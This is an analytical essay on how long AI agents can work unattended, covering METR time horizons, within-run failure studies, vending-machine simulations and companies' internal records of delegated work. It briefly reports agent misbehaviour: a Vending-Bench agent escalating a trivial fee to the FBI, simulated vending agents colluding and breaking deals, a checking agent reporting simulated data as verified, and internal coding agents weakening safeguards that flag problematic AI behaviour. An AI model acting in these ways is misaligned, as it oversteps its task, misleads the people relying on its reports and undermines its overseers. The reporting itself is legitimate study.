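Hamilton fitted the Weibull curve to METR's data and found a κ below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the constant hazard was probably wrong. He changed his mind because every model's κ was significantly below 1. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

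The newer models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was no lower. The people who attempted METR's tasks had a lower κ than the agents, about 0.37. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would therefore do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

The data don't show whether the Weibull curve is better than METR's logistic one. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each curve fitted better on seven. METR also found that the two predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit. They roughly agree around 50% success. With METR's correction for noisy task times, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 6 hours 49 minutes on the Weibull curve and 7 hours 38 minutes on the logistic one.

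The two curves differ at very high and very low success rates. According to Ord, the 99% horizon in Hamilton's fits is a twentieth of the logistic figure. The gap in the table is only twofold because both curves there pass through the same two points. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at very high success rates.

The estimates of κ are uncertain too. METR's published horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a κ of about 0.5, but the fit with a single slope for all models implies 0.69.

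### A curve across tasks is not a record of a run

Hamilton called a falling hazard reassuring and took it to mean that agents get better as they go along. If so, an agent that was doing well when the developer went to bed would be unlikely to fail later.

METR's curve compares results on different tasks, some of which take a person ten minutes and others ten hours. It doesn't show how an agent's performance changes during a run. The success rate at ten hours comes from runs on ten-hour tasks, and the failures may have happened at any point in those runs.

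Suppose a test suite has ten tasks at each of four lengths: one, two, four and eight hours. An agent always solves six of the ten at each length and never solves the other four, so its success rate is 60% at every length. If these rates tracked a single set of runs over time, they would mean that the agent has a 40% chance of failing in the first hour and no chance of failing after that. But the agent may have made its fatal mistakes at any point in the runs that failed.

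Suppose two agents both have these results. One always makes its fatal mistake a tenth of the way through a task, and the other nine tenths of the way through. On the unsolved eight-hour tasks, the first agent goes wrong after completing work that would take a human 48 minutes, and the second after work that would take 7 hours 12 minutes. They have the same time horizon and the same κ, but the developer could usefully leave the second agent alone nine times as long.

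The mixture doesn't have to be this extreme. Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper that tasks may differ in their risk per minute. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half 16 hours. Overall success is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. The risk is constant within each task, but it appears to fall from 27% in the first hour to about 6% an hour between hours four and eight, because the longer tasks that the agent completes are mostly of the safer kind.

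The same could be true of the people, since METR pooled the results of stronger and weaker programmers. Part of the difference between 0.37 and 0.67 may therefore come from who was tested.

GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third, which suggests that real test suites are mixtures of this kind. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* by Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) provides more direct evidence. The paper studies programs that try to predict from the start of a run whether the agent will fail, and scores each one by how often it rates a failed run as riskier than a successful one. Guessing would score 50%.

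In 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, a score based only on how often the same model had failed the same task ranked 95% of pairs of runs correctly. A program that read the first five turns of each run ranked 69% correctly. When both runs in a pair were by the same model on the same task, the program ranked only 54% correctly after five turns and 65% after 20. In another 67,074 runs by a Qwen model, this accuracy stayed at about 50% from the second turn to the twentieth.

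So if the developer watches the first few minutes before going to bed, they may learn whether the job suits the agent, but probably not whether this run will succeed. A person might notice things these programs miss. Still, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated that stopping runs early would be worthwhile only if a program correctly ranked about 84 to 93% of pairs of runs on the same task.

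### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

To measure decline within a run, researchers have to score the agent's work at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task so simple that almost any model can do one step of it. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a decline could come only from the length of the run.

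A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of those tested in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. The models' accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on, even though the researchers counted a correct addition to a wrong total as correct.

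The decline could have come from the growing amount of text the model had to read or from the mistakes in that text. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced each model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. The largest models were still nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but did worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text.

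In this experiment, the hazard rises during a run, whereas curves across tasks seem to show it falling. Self-conditioning can't explain an agent's first mistake, but it makes that mistake more harmful the longer nobody checks the run.

Larger models were just as susceptible, but models that reason before answering were not. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 kept their accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

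Reasoning also allowed models to do far more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues put many words into one turn and required 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The largest models that answered without reasoning could not get past six steps. If GPT-5's errors were spread evenly, it made about one error every 10,000 steps.

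An agent chooses its own steps, and it can't ignore its earlier answers as easily as a model adding numbers can. Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that whether a step in such a test was correct is often a matter of opinion.

### Where mistakes enter a run

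*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 89 command-line tasks. Each run was labelled with the mistake that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. An AI model drafted the labels, and two people checked each run. In half of the runs, the agent had made the deciding mistake by step 7 and was beyond recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came only around step 16.

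Runs in the full dataset, including successful ones, averaged about 35 steps, so step 7 is a fifth of the way through an average run. That is close to the median of 18% in the November 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. In the question-answering runs that made up most of their sample, the failure typically became visible another 67% of a run later, so a developer who waits for visible signs of trouble will usually be too late.

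The agents often had the information they needed to catch their mistakes. In 72% of the 95 failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in nearly nine out of ten of these cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so the same problem came back in another form.

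If fatal mistakes were rare and equally likely at every moment, the median fatal mistake would come about halfway through the run. The early clustering therefore suggests that the hazard really falls within a run, perhaps because agents make their most important choices at the beginning. But agents may also go wrong immediately on tasks beyond their abilities, which is the mixture problem again. Failed runs can also continue long after the mistake, which makes it look early as a share of the run. Neither study can rule out these explanations, because a hazard rate also depends on how long the successful runs went without a fatal mistake.

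Wang and colleagues' labels are less certain than Zhao and colleagues' because Claude produced them and nobody has yet checked a sample by hand. In 59% of the 88 runs that already had a human label for the decisive step, Claude's choice was within one step of that label. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so this recent study covers older agents.

### Sudden collapse and slow drift

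The tasks in these studies are short compared with a night's work. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents over much longer runs. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and refill the machine. Each job is easy, but a run lasted up to 2,000 messages and took five to ten hours of real time.

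Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But its worst run ended with $476 and no sales. Every model had runs that collapsed, usually over a trivial misunderstanding. The agent received a delivery date, assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to put them in the machine. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In one o3-mini run, the agent began typing its tool commands as ordinary text and did nothing useful for the remaining 1,300 messages or so.

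Later versions of the test are harder, and newer models last longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a simulated year in which deliveries are delayed and suppliers try to take advantage of the agent. In a competitive version reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182. That average could still include a run that collapsed.

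*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for individual runs. Five recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, three times. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital of 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged about 309,000 yuan, compared with 211,000 for a simple set of stock-keeping rules. The other four models averaged less than the rules did.

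None of these runs collapsed like the ones in 2025, but AutoVend delivers orders before the agent starts its day, which removes the trap that caused most of those collapses. In 13 of the 15 runs, daily growth in assets was still lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45. Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times, even though some of them weren't selling. In the last order, it bought 80 more units of one that wasn't selling, when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. Demand and stock levels also changed over the period, so Shi and colleagues can't say how much of the slowdown the agents caused.

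Runs by the same model also still differ widely. Kimi K3's final assets varied by 46% of their average, even though each run began in the same simulated world.

Someone who leaves an agent alone needs different precautions against collapse and drift. A simple alarm can catch a collapse. If the o3-mini agent's owner had asked for a message after three days without a sale, they could have restarted it and lost little. An alarm like that would not have gone off in AutoVend, where the machines kept selling. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash even earned more gross profit late in its runs than early on, but higher warehouse and delivery costs used up most of the increase. Its owner would have noticed this only by comparing both costs and sales with earlier weeks.

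The same goes for neglect time. If performance drifts down gradually, the developer can set a lowest acceptable quality, but if it collapses suddenly, they have to set an acceptable risk of collapse. As with the robots, an average curve doesn't show whether performance drifts or collapses.

### What can lengthen a run

Ord's formula assumes that any mistake ends the attempt. If the agent notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes in time, only the rest are fatal, and the half-life becomes

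T / (1 − c)

where T is the half-life without repairs. Repairing half of all mistakes doubles it, and repairing nine in ten makes it ten times as long. Going from 90% to 95% then doubles it again, so small improvements in an agent that already corrects itself well can greatly extend how long it lasts. The failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied contain almost no complete repairs, but this says little about c, because a run in which the agent repaired everything would usually have succeeded.

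Telling a model to check its own work does not reliably raise c. Sinha and colleagues asked their models to verify the running total on every turn. The Gemma models did better at first, but the checking filled their context windows, and their accuracy then collapsed sooner than without it. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

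Removing old text worked better. The models lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues let them see only the most recent turns, since there were fewer old mistakes to copy. Adding numbers is ideal for this because the model needs only the last total, whereas an agent moving a database may need a decision it made hours earlier. Yet in Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its own history. Running out of memory did not seem to cause the collapses either, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up.

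An agent can save notes on what it deletes from its working text, but they help only if it records the right things and rereads them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day's business but never looked at the summaries. The AutoVend agents also had a notebook. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to put four units of a product into each of four machines when only three units were left in the warehouse. It got an error and corrected the order. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests and corrected them again. Shi and colleagues distinguish correcting an error immediately from learning not to repeat it.

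Restoring an earlier saved state is often not enough to rescue a failed run. Wang and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated it.

Wang and colleagues also judged which other measures could have caught each failure. Automated tests could have caught the failure in 21% of the runs, and rules for detecting a stalled agent in 40%. A separate AI model could have caught it in 74% by reading the evidence the agents had ignored. These are upper limits, because the researchers didn't rerun the agents with the measures in place, and a checker that sees the right evidence may still misjudge it.

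Checks also need to come early. In the database move, the developer could have told the agent to compare the first hundred copied orders with the payment company's records before copying more, instead of leaving the whole comparison until morning. The agent could then have corrected the time zone and copied the other orders while the developer slept.

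## How often agents need help in real work

METR's tasks give an agent few reasons to ask for help, because the instructions are complete and a program can check the result. In a developer's own work, the instructions are usually less complete, and there is no ready-made program to check, for example, whether a database was moved correctly.

In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa explains why it is hard to build tests that don't overestimate how well AI performs in real work. AI companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a reward for success makes the successful behaviour more likely. Companies could also train on any task that a program can score, so METR would have to make its tests more realistic than the companies' training. Most jobs that take people months also require working with others, which METR's tasks don't.

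### Untidy tasks and stricter judges

Kwa and colleagues measured part of this difference in 2025. They rated the longer tasks in their first suite for 16 kinds of messiness, such as having to search for information or being unable to undo a mistake. Among tasks of the same length, each extra kind lowered the agents' success rate by roughly 8%. These results come from models released up to early 2025, and newer ones may cope better. But the suite left out the messiest work, since none of its tasks had more than eight of the 16 kinds and the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

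Agents also do worse when a person judges the result. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, agents fix reported problems in open-source programs, and automatic tests decide whether each fix works. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), the people who maintain such programs rejected half of the fixes that had passed, because the code was poor or broke the project's conventions. In August 2025, METR found a wider gap with an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks but produced no work that was ready to merge.

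Some rejected fixes need only a few minutes of tidying, so a rejection doesn't mean that the agent's overnight work was wasted. Still, the choice of judge can greatly change a time horizon. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work at every task length, even a task that the agent always passed would have only a 50% chance of acceptance, so the agent would have no 80% horizon.

### Screens, coffee and freelance jobs

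Horizons outside software and research can be very different, though Kwa reports that those for mathematics were fairly similar. For 2025 models, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a screen. If the same ratio applied to Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes, but the ratio may have changed a lot since then as models got better at reading images. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

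Even within software, task length can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from paid freelance jobs. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours of engineering it needs, but price didn't correlate with the models' success rates, and Kwa doesn't know why.

### Judgement

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement to METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has helped most in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research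 direction.

Tests on office work give similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of AI ability.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports similar complaints from interviews with OpenAI staff, who criticized the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". But they also said that Codex had helped generate key insights behind the training of GPT-6.2 Astra.

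Poor judgement is especially problematic when an agent runs unattended. If a test fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but a bad database design causes no immediate error, and the developer may discover the problem only after building other features on top of it.

However, agents have done better on some real projects than a naive reading of METR's time horizons would predict. Cotra's examples are writing a web browser, writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run), and porting a very large game, which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, and the agents had very exact specifications for all these projects.

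Porting a program has the same advantage, because the old version shows what the new one must do. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a large tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language in 11 days. But an engineer supervised the work throughout, so the port doesn't show how far the agents would have got unattended.

### OpenAI's records of delegated work

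The best evidence on how often agents need help comes from companies that record the tasks their own staff give agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers the company's whole research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours received at least one intervention, though the agent may not always have needed it.

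OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the tasks, and grouped them by the estimated time a human would take. It counted only tasks whose outcome the agent could determine. Leaving out the others can change the success rate a good deal. For example, if 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 20 fail and 20 are uncertain, the calculated success rate is 75%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The uncertain tasks may also be the ones where a developer would be least likely to notice a mistake.

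OpenAI published a second report under the same main title on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents completed a task without human intervention:

| Estimated human task time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed some of the remaining tasks with help. These rates aren't directly comparable with METR's, because METR's agents never get help and are never interrupted by a person who would rather do the job differently. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so the November rates can't be combined with the September finding to calculate how often agents succeeded with help.

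The kind of task mattered as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks when monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% when writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring is mostly waiting, so an agent that does it well might run unattended for days without having a long time horizon.

Because of this difference, the overall success rate can rise even if the agents don't improve. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of tasks, the rate would rise to 63% with the same agents. A similar shift may have happened, since OpenAI saw a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the improvement since March doesn't measure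 ability alone.

The agents' running time shows even less about how much help they needed. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or 45.6 hours, which is equivalent to nearly two agents running around the clock. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. These figures have the same weakness as the fan-out that Olsen and Wood measured by counting active robots, because an agent repeating a failed fix still counts as active.

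In September, OpenAI reported that its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure measures running time, so it would have been the same if the agents had been stuck throughout. Fortune (2026) wrongly described it as more than three days of research output for every day that the human researchers worked.

The Rundown AI reports that, according to Anthropic's internal figures, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so a task could count even if an engineer watched from beginning to end.

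### Naam's comparison

Naam argues that these internal records contradict the best-known charts of AI progress. For the companies' own models at an 80% success rate, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. OpenAI's figure comes from its November report, and Google's comes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results.

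Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. If the smaller ratios are based on similar internal horizons, using the best model instead of each company's own makes the gap about four times as large.

OpenAI's published success rates roughly support the 12 minutes. METR's formula needs a single length for each group of tasks, so take 2.8 hours for the tasks of two to four hours and 5.7 hours for those of four to eight. The rates then imply these horizons for work without intervention:

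| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

This calculation is rough, because two success rates are barely enough to determine the curve, and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data begin. But the October result is close to Naam's, and it fits Naam's claim that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecast.

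The benchmark side of the comparison is weaker because Naam extrapolated these models' horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rather than using ones METR had measured. ECI combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam discusses the objection that it may not be the ideal measure. Hong's test gives some reason to agree, since a top score on the index did not mean a model could do Epoch AI's own work to its standard.

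The gap is smaller if we use a horizon that METR measured instead of an extrapolation. METR measured an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is about five or six times OpenAI's internal figure. The gap is probably wider for the newer models that OpenAI's researchers had in October.

Part of the gap may come from how each side measures human time. METR times people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's September report describes task length only as the estimated time a human would take, and that person could be one of OpenAI's own researchers. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. At that ratio, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours would take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. This difference alone could account for a sixfold gap and much of a 33-fold one.

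Naam also responds to the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to find the bug behind a strange result when the result is correct, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as the hardware allows. If one in ten of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on the others, instead of 16. If one in five were impossible, it would give 44 minutes, and even a perfect agent would only just reach 80% on the full set. Impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of two or three, but not a factor of 33.

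It's harder to tell which way the choice of tasks skews the comparison. If researchers keep for themselves the work they expect agents to fail at, the internal success rates are too high to represent research as a whole. If they give agents vague or tedious jobs that nobody else wants, the rates may be too low. Researchers may also step in when the agent would have succeeded alone, so a task it could have finished is recorded as one that needed help.

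Naam's ratios show that a benchmark horizon guarantees little in a workplace, but they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. A developer whose jobs resemble OpenAI's, and who times them as an insider would, should expect an 80% chance of unaided success only on jobs of perhaps a quarter of an hour. That figure is the time a person would need to do the job, so it doesn't mean that the agent needs attention every quarter of an hour.

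### Run lengths and interruptions at Anthropic

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code recorded running time, which OpenAI's success rates don't measure. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, mostly because the requests were small. A request for a new label on a button, for example, leads to a short turn however capable the agent is.

New users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of their sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action. Users who turn on automatic approval may therefore still be supervising the agent closely.

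A simple count of interruptions can overstate how often agents need help. In 32% of cases, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. But in another 14%, the agent might have carried on well, because the user either already had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step personally (7%).

When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to ask for missing passwords or other access in 12%, and to seek approval for an action in 11%. A developer can prevent many of the requests for access by setting up the accounts before leaving the agent to run. Choices between approaches are harder to settle in advance, because the developer may not know about them until the agent reaches them.

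Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence that the agents became more useful to people who supervised them. It is weaker evidence about how they would do unattended, because one intervention counts the same whether it comes in the fifth minute or the fiftieth.

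### Estimating neglect time from a record of runs

OpenAI's published rates show whether anyone stepped in, but not when. Anthropic's turn lengths show when a turn ended, but a turn can end with the work right or wrong. A developer who records both when someone stepped in and whether the work was right can estimate their own agent's neglect time, which is how long its work stays acceptable without attention.

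For each run, the developer needs to know how long the agent had been running when trouble first began. Many runs will have no trouble. A run that finishes correctly after 40 minutes shows that the agent can last at least that long on such work, but not how much longer it would have lasted. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Leaving these runs out would make the agent look worse than it is, because they include its best work.

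If a developer stepped in and the agent did need help, the trouble began when the agent first needed it, which may be well before the developer noticed. If the agent didn't need help, the run is censored at the moment the developer stepped in, since nobody knows how long it would have gone on without trouble. A mistake that nobody noticed during the run counts as trouble from the moment the agent made it, even if the developer found it a week later.

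Here is a small invented example. A developer has given the same agent eight similar jobs and read through all the results.

| Run | What happened | Time recorded | Trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent asked a question that only the developer could answer | 20 min | Yes |
| 2 | The developer stepped in to change a harmless file name | 30 min | No, censored |
| 3 | The agent finished correctly | 40 min | No, censored |
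| 4 | The agent finished after 90 minutes, but had built on a wrong assumption since minute 50 | 50 min | Yes |
| 5 | The agent finished correctly | 60 min | No, censored |
| 6 | The agent began repeating a failed fix at minute 70, and the developer stepped in at minute 75 | 70 min | Yes |
| 7 | The agent finished correctly | 100 min | No, censored |
| 8 | The agent finished correctly | 120 min | No, censored |

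The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to study survival, estimates the share of runs that would still be free of trouble at each time. Whenever trouble occurs, it multiplies the previous share by the fraction of the remaining runs that escaped:

after 20 minutes: 7/8 = 88%

after 50 minutes: 7/8 × 4/5 = 70%

after 70 minutes: 7/8 × 4/5 × 2/3 = 47%

The second step uses 4/5 because only five runs were still under observation at 50 minutes. Run 1 had already had trouble, and observation of runs 2 and 3 had ended without any.

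If the developer accepts a 50% chance of trouble, the neglect time is about 70 minutes. To keep that chance at or below 20%, they should come back before minute 50. The records don't justify a 12-hour absence, because no run lasted longer than two hours.

These estimates depend on how the developer treats the runs. Using only the three runs with trouble would lower the median from 70 minutes to 50. If the developer counted every intervention as needed and never discovered the fault in run 4, the estimated share of runs without trouble would be 75% after 30 minutes and 56% after 75 minutes. The first figure would understate the agent's reliability over a short absence, and the second would overstate it over a long one.

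Eight runs are far too few for a firm estimate. The agent ran into three problems in 490 minutes of observed work, or about one every 163 minutes. If the chance of a problem per minute is constant, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one problem an hour to one every 13 hours. More runs would narrow the interval, but only if the jobs are alike. Success varied a lot between monitoring and serving code at OpenAI, so the developer should keep separate records for different kinds of work.

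The developer may also be unsure whether an intervention was needed. When possible, they can check by saving the agent's state just before stepping in and letting a copy continue without help. If the copy finishes correctly, the intervention wasn't needed. Without such a test, treating doubtful cases as censored can make the estimated neglect time too long, because people tend to step in when a run already looks wrong.

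Agents sometimes stop because a rule requires them to. In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The agent had done its work well, but it would have waited all night if no one had answered. The developer should record such approvals separately from other stops, since changing the agent's permissions would remove them without changing its ability. Whether to change the permissions depends on how much harm a bad fix could do.

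Some faults appear only after the work seems finished. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. An agent can also complete its task but do damage elsewhere. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

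A developer who can't read every result closely can check a random sample of the runs that seemed to go well. If they check one in four, each fault they find represents about four among all the runs that seemed to go well.

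## How quickly the estimates go out of date

A developer's record of runs describes one agent, and a better one is usually available within months. METR's measurements also go out of date, but the speed of change is well documented for them. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal, who cites the news site The Information.

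### From seven months to 3.6

METR saw signs of a speed-up in March 2025, when it noted that horizons might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 gave a doubling time of about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone.

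If the longest horizon doubles every D months, then after m months it has grown by a factor of

2^(m/D)

| Doubling time | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (March 2025) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 4 months (early 2026) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 |

At the latest pace, the best model's time horizon is about three times the record from six months earlier and ten times the record from a year earlier. ErnestScribbler found that varying the human times changed the doubling time by at most 10%. An error of that size would put the one-year increase between 8 and 13 times.

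These factors apply to whichever model is best at the time, so a developer still using Opus 4.6 in December has an agent with the same 12-hour horizon it had in February.

Extrapolating from a single model's horizon also works badly. METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the record would have reached about 40 hours by 20 November 2026, which happens to match the work week that METR reported that day. The same calculation from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, first published on 20 February, gives 68 hours. Opus 4.6 may have been ahead of the trend, or its horizon may have been overestimated.

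The 80% horizon seems to have grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, whose results METR published ten months apart, the 50% horizon rose from 92 minutes to 12 hours, doubling every 3.4 months. The 80% horizon rose from 20 minutes to a little over an hour, doubling every five to six months. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* also noted that growth in the 80% chart appeared to return to its earlier pace after o3. Part of the difference may come from the flat curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6. Even so, a developer who needs 80% reliability shouldn't assume that a year-old figure is ten times too short.

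### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted how long the longest AI time horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra chose a higher median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

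METR published its first result for Opus 4.6 five weeks later. By 5 March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. Cotra no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and now guessed that the time horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

If the best models had reached about 40 hours by late November, they were at the top of Cotra's January range. Another six weeks at the same pace would take them to about 52 hours by the end of the year, roughly half the March guess. The January forecast relied too much on the old doubling time. The March forecast started from a 12-hour estimate that several reasonable ways of fitting the curve would have lowered. But METR's November suite contains different tasks, so it isn't a clean test of either forecast.

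Longer forecasts have gone out of date even faster. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa still stood by the original paper's extrapolation that AI would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. A horizon that starts at 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months would reach 167 hours in the middle of 2027.

### When a test suite runs out of hard tasks

METR can measure an agent's time horizon well only if its suite has enough tasks that the agent fails. Once the agent passes most of the tasks in the suite, the suite is saturated, and the task length at which the agent's success rate drops to 50% is either estimated from a few long tasks or longer than any task in the suite.

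The tasks behind METR's original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). On those tasks, the upper confidence limit for Opus 4.5 was more than 20 hours, over four times its estimated horizon. METR announced a larger task suite on 29 January in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which reported much narrower confidence intervals for recent models. But three weeks later, the upper limit for Opus 4.6 on the new suite was more than five times its estimate. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

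Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to do them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. For 160-hour tasks, the same plan would take 16,000 hours. If the longest horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows fivefold in a little over eight months, so METR would need the 160-hour tasks less than a year after the 32-hour ones.

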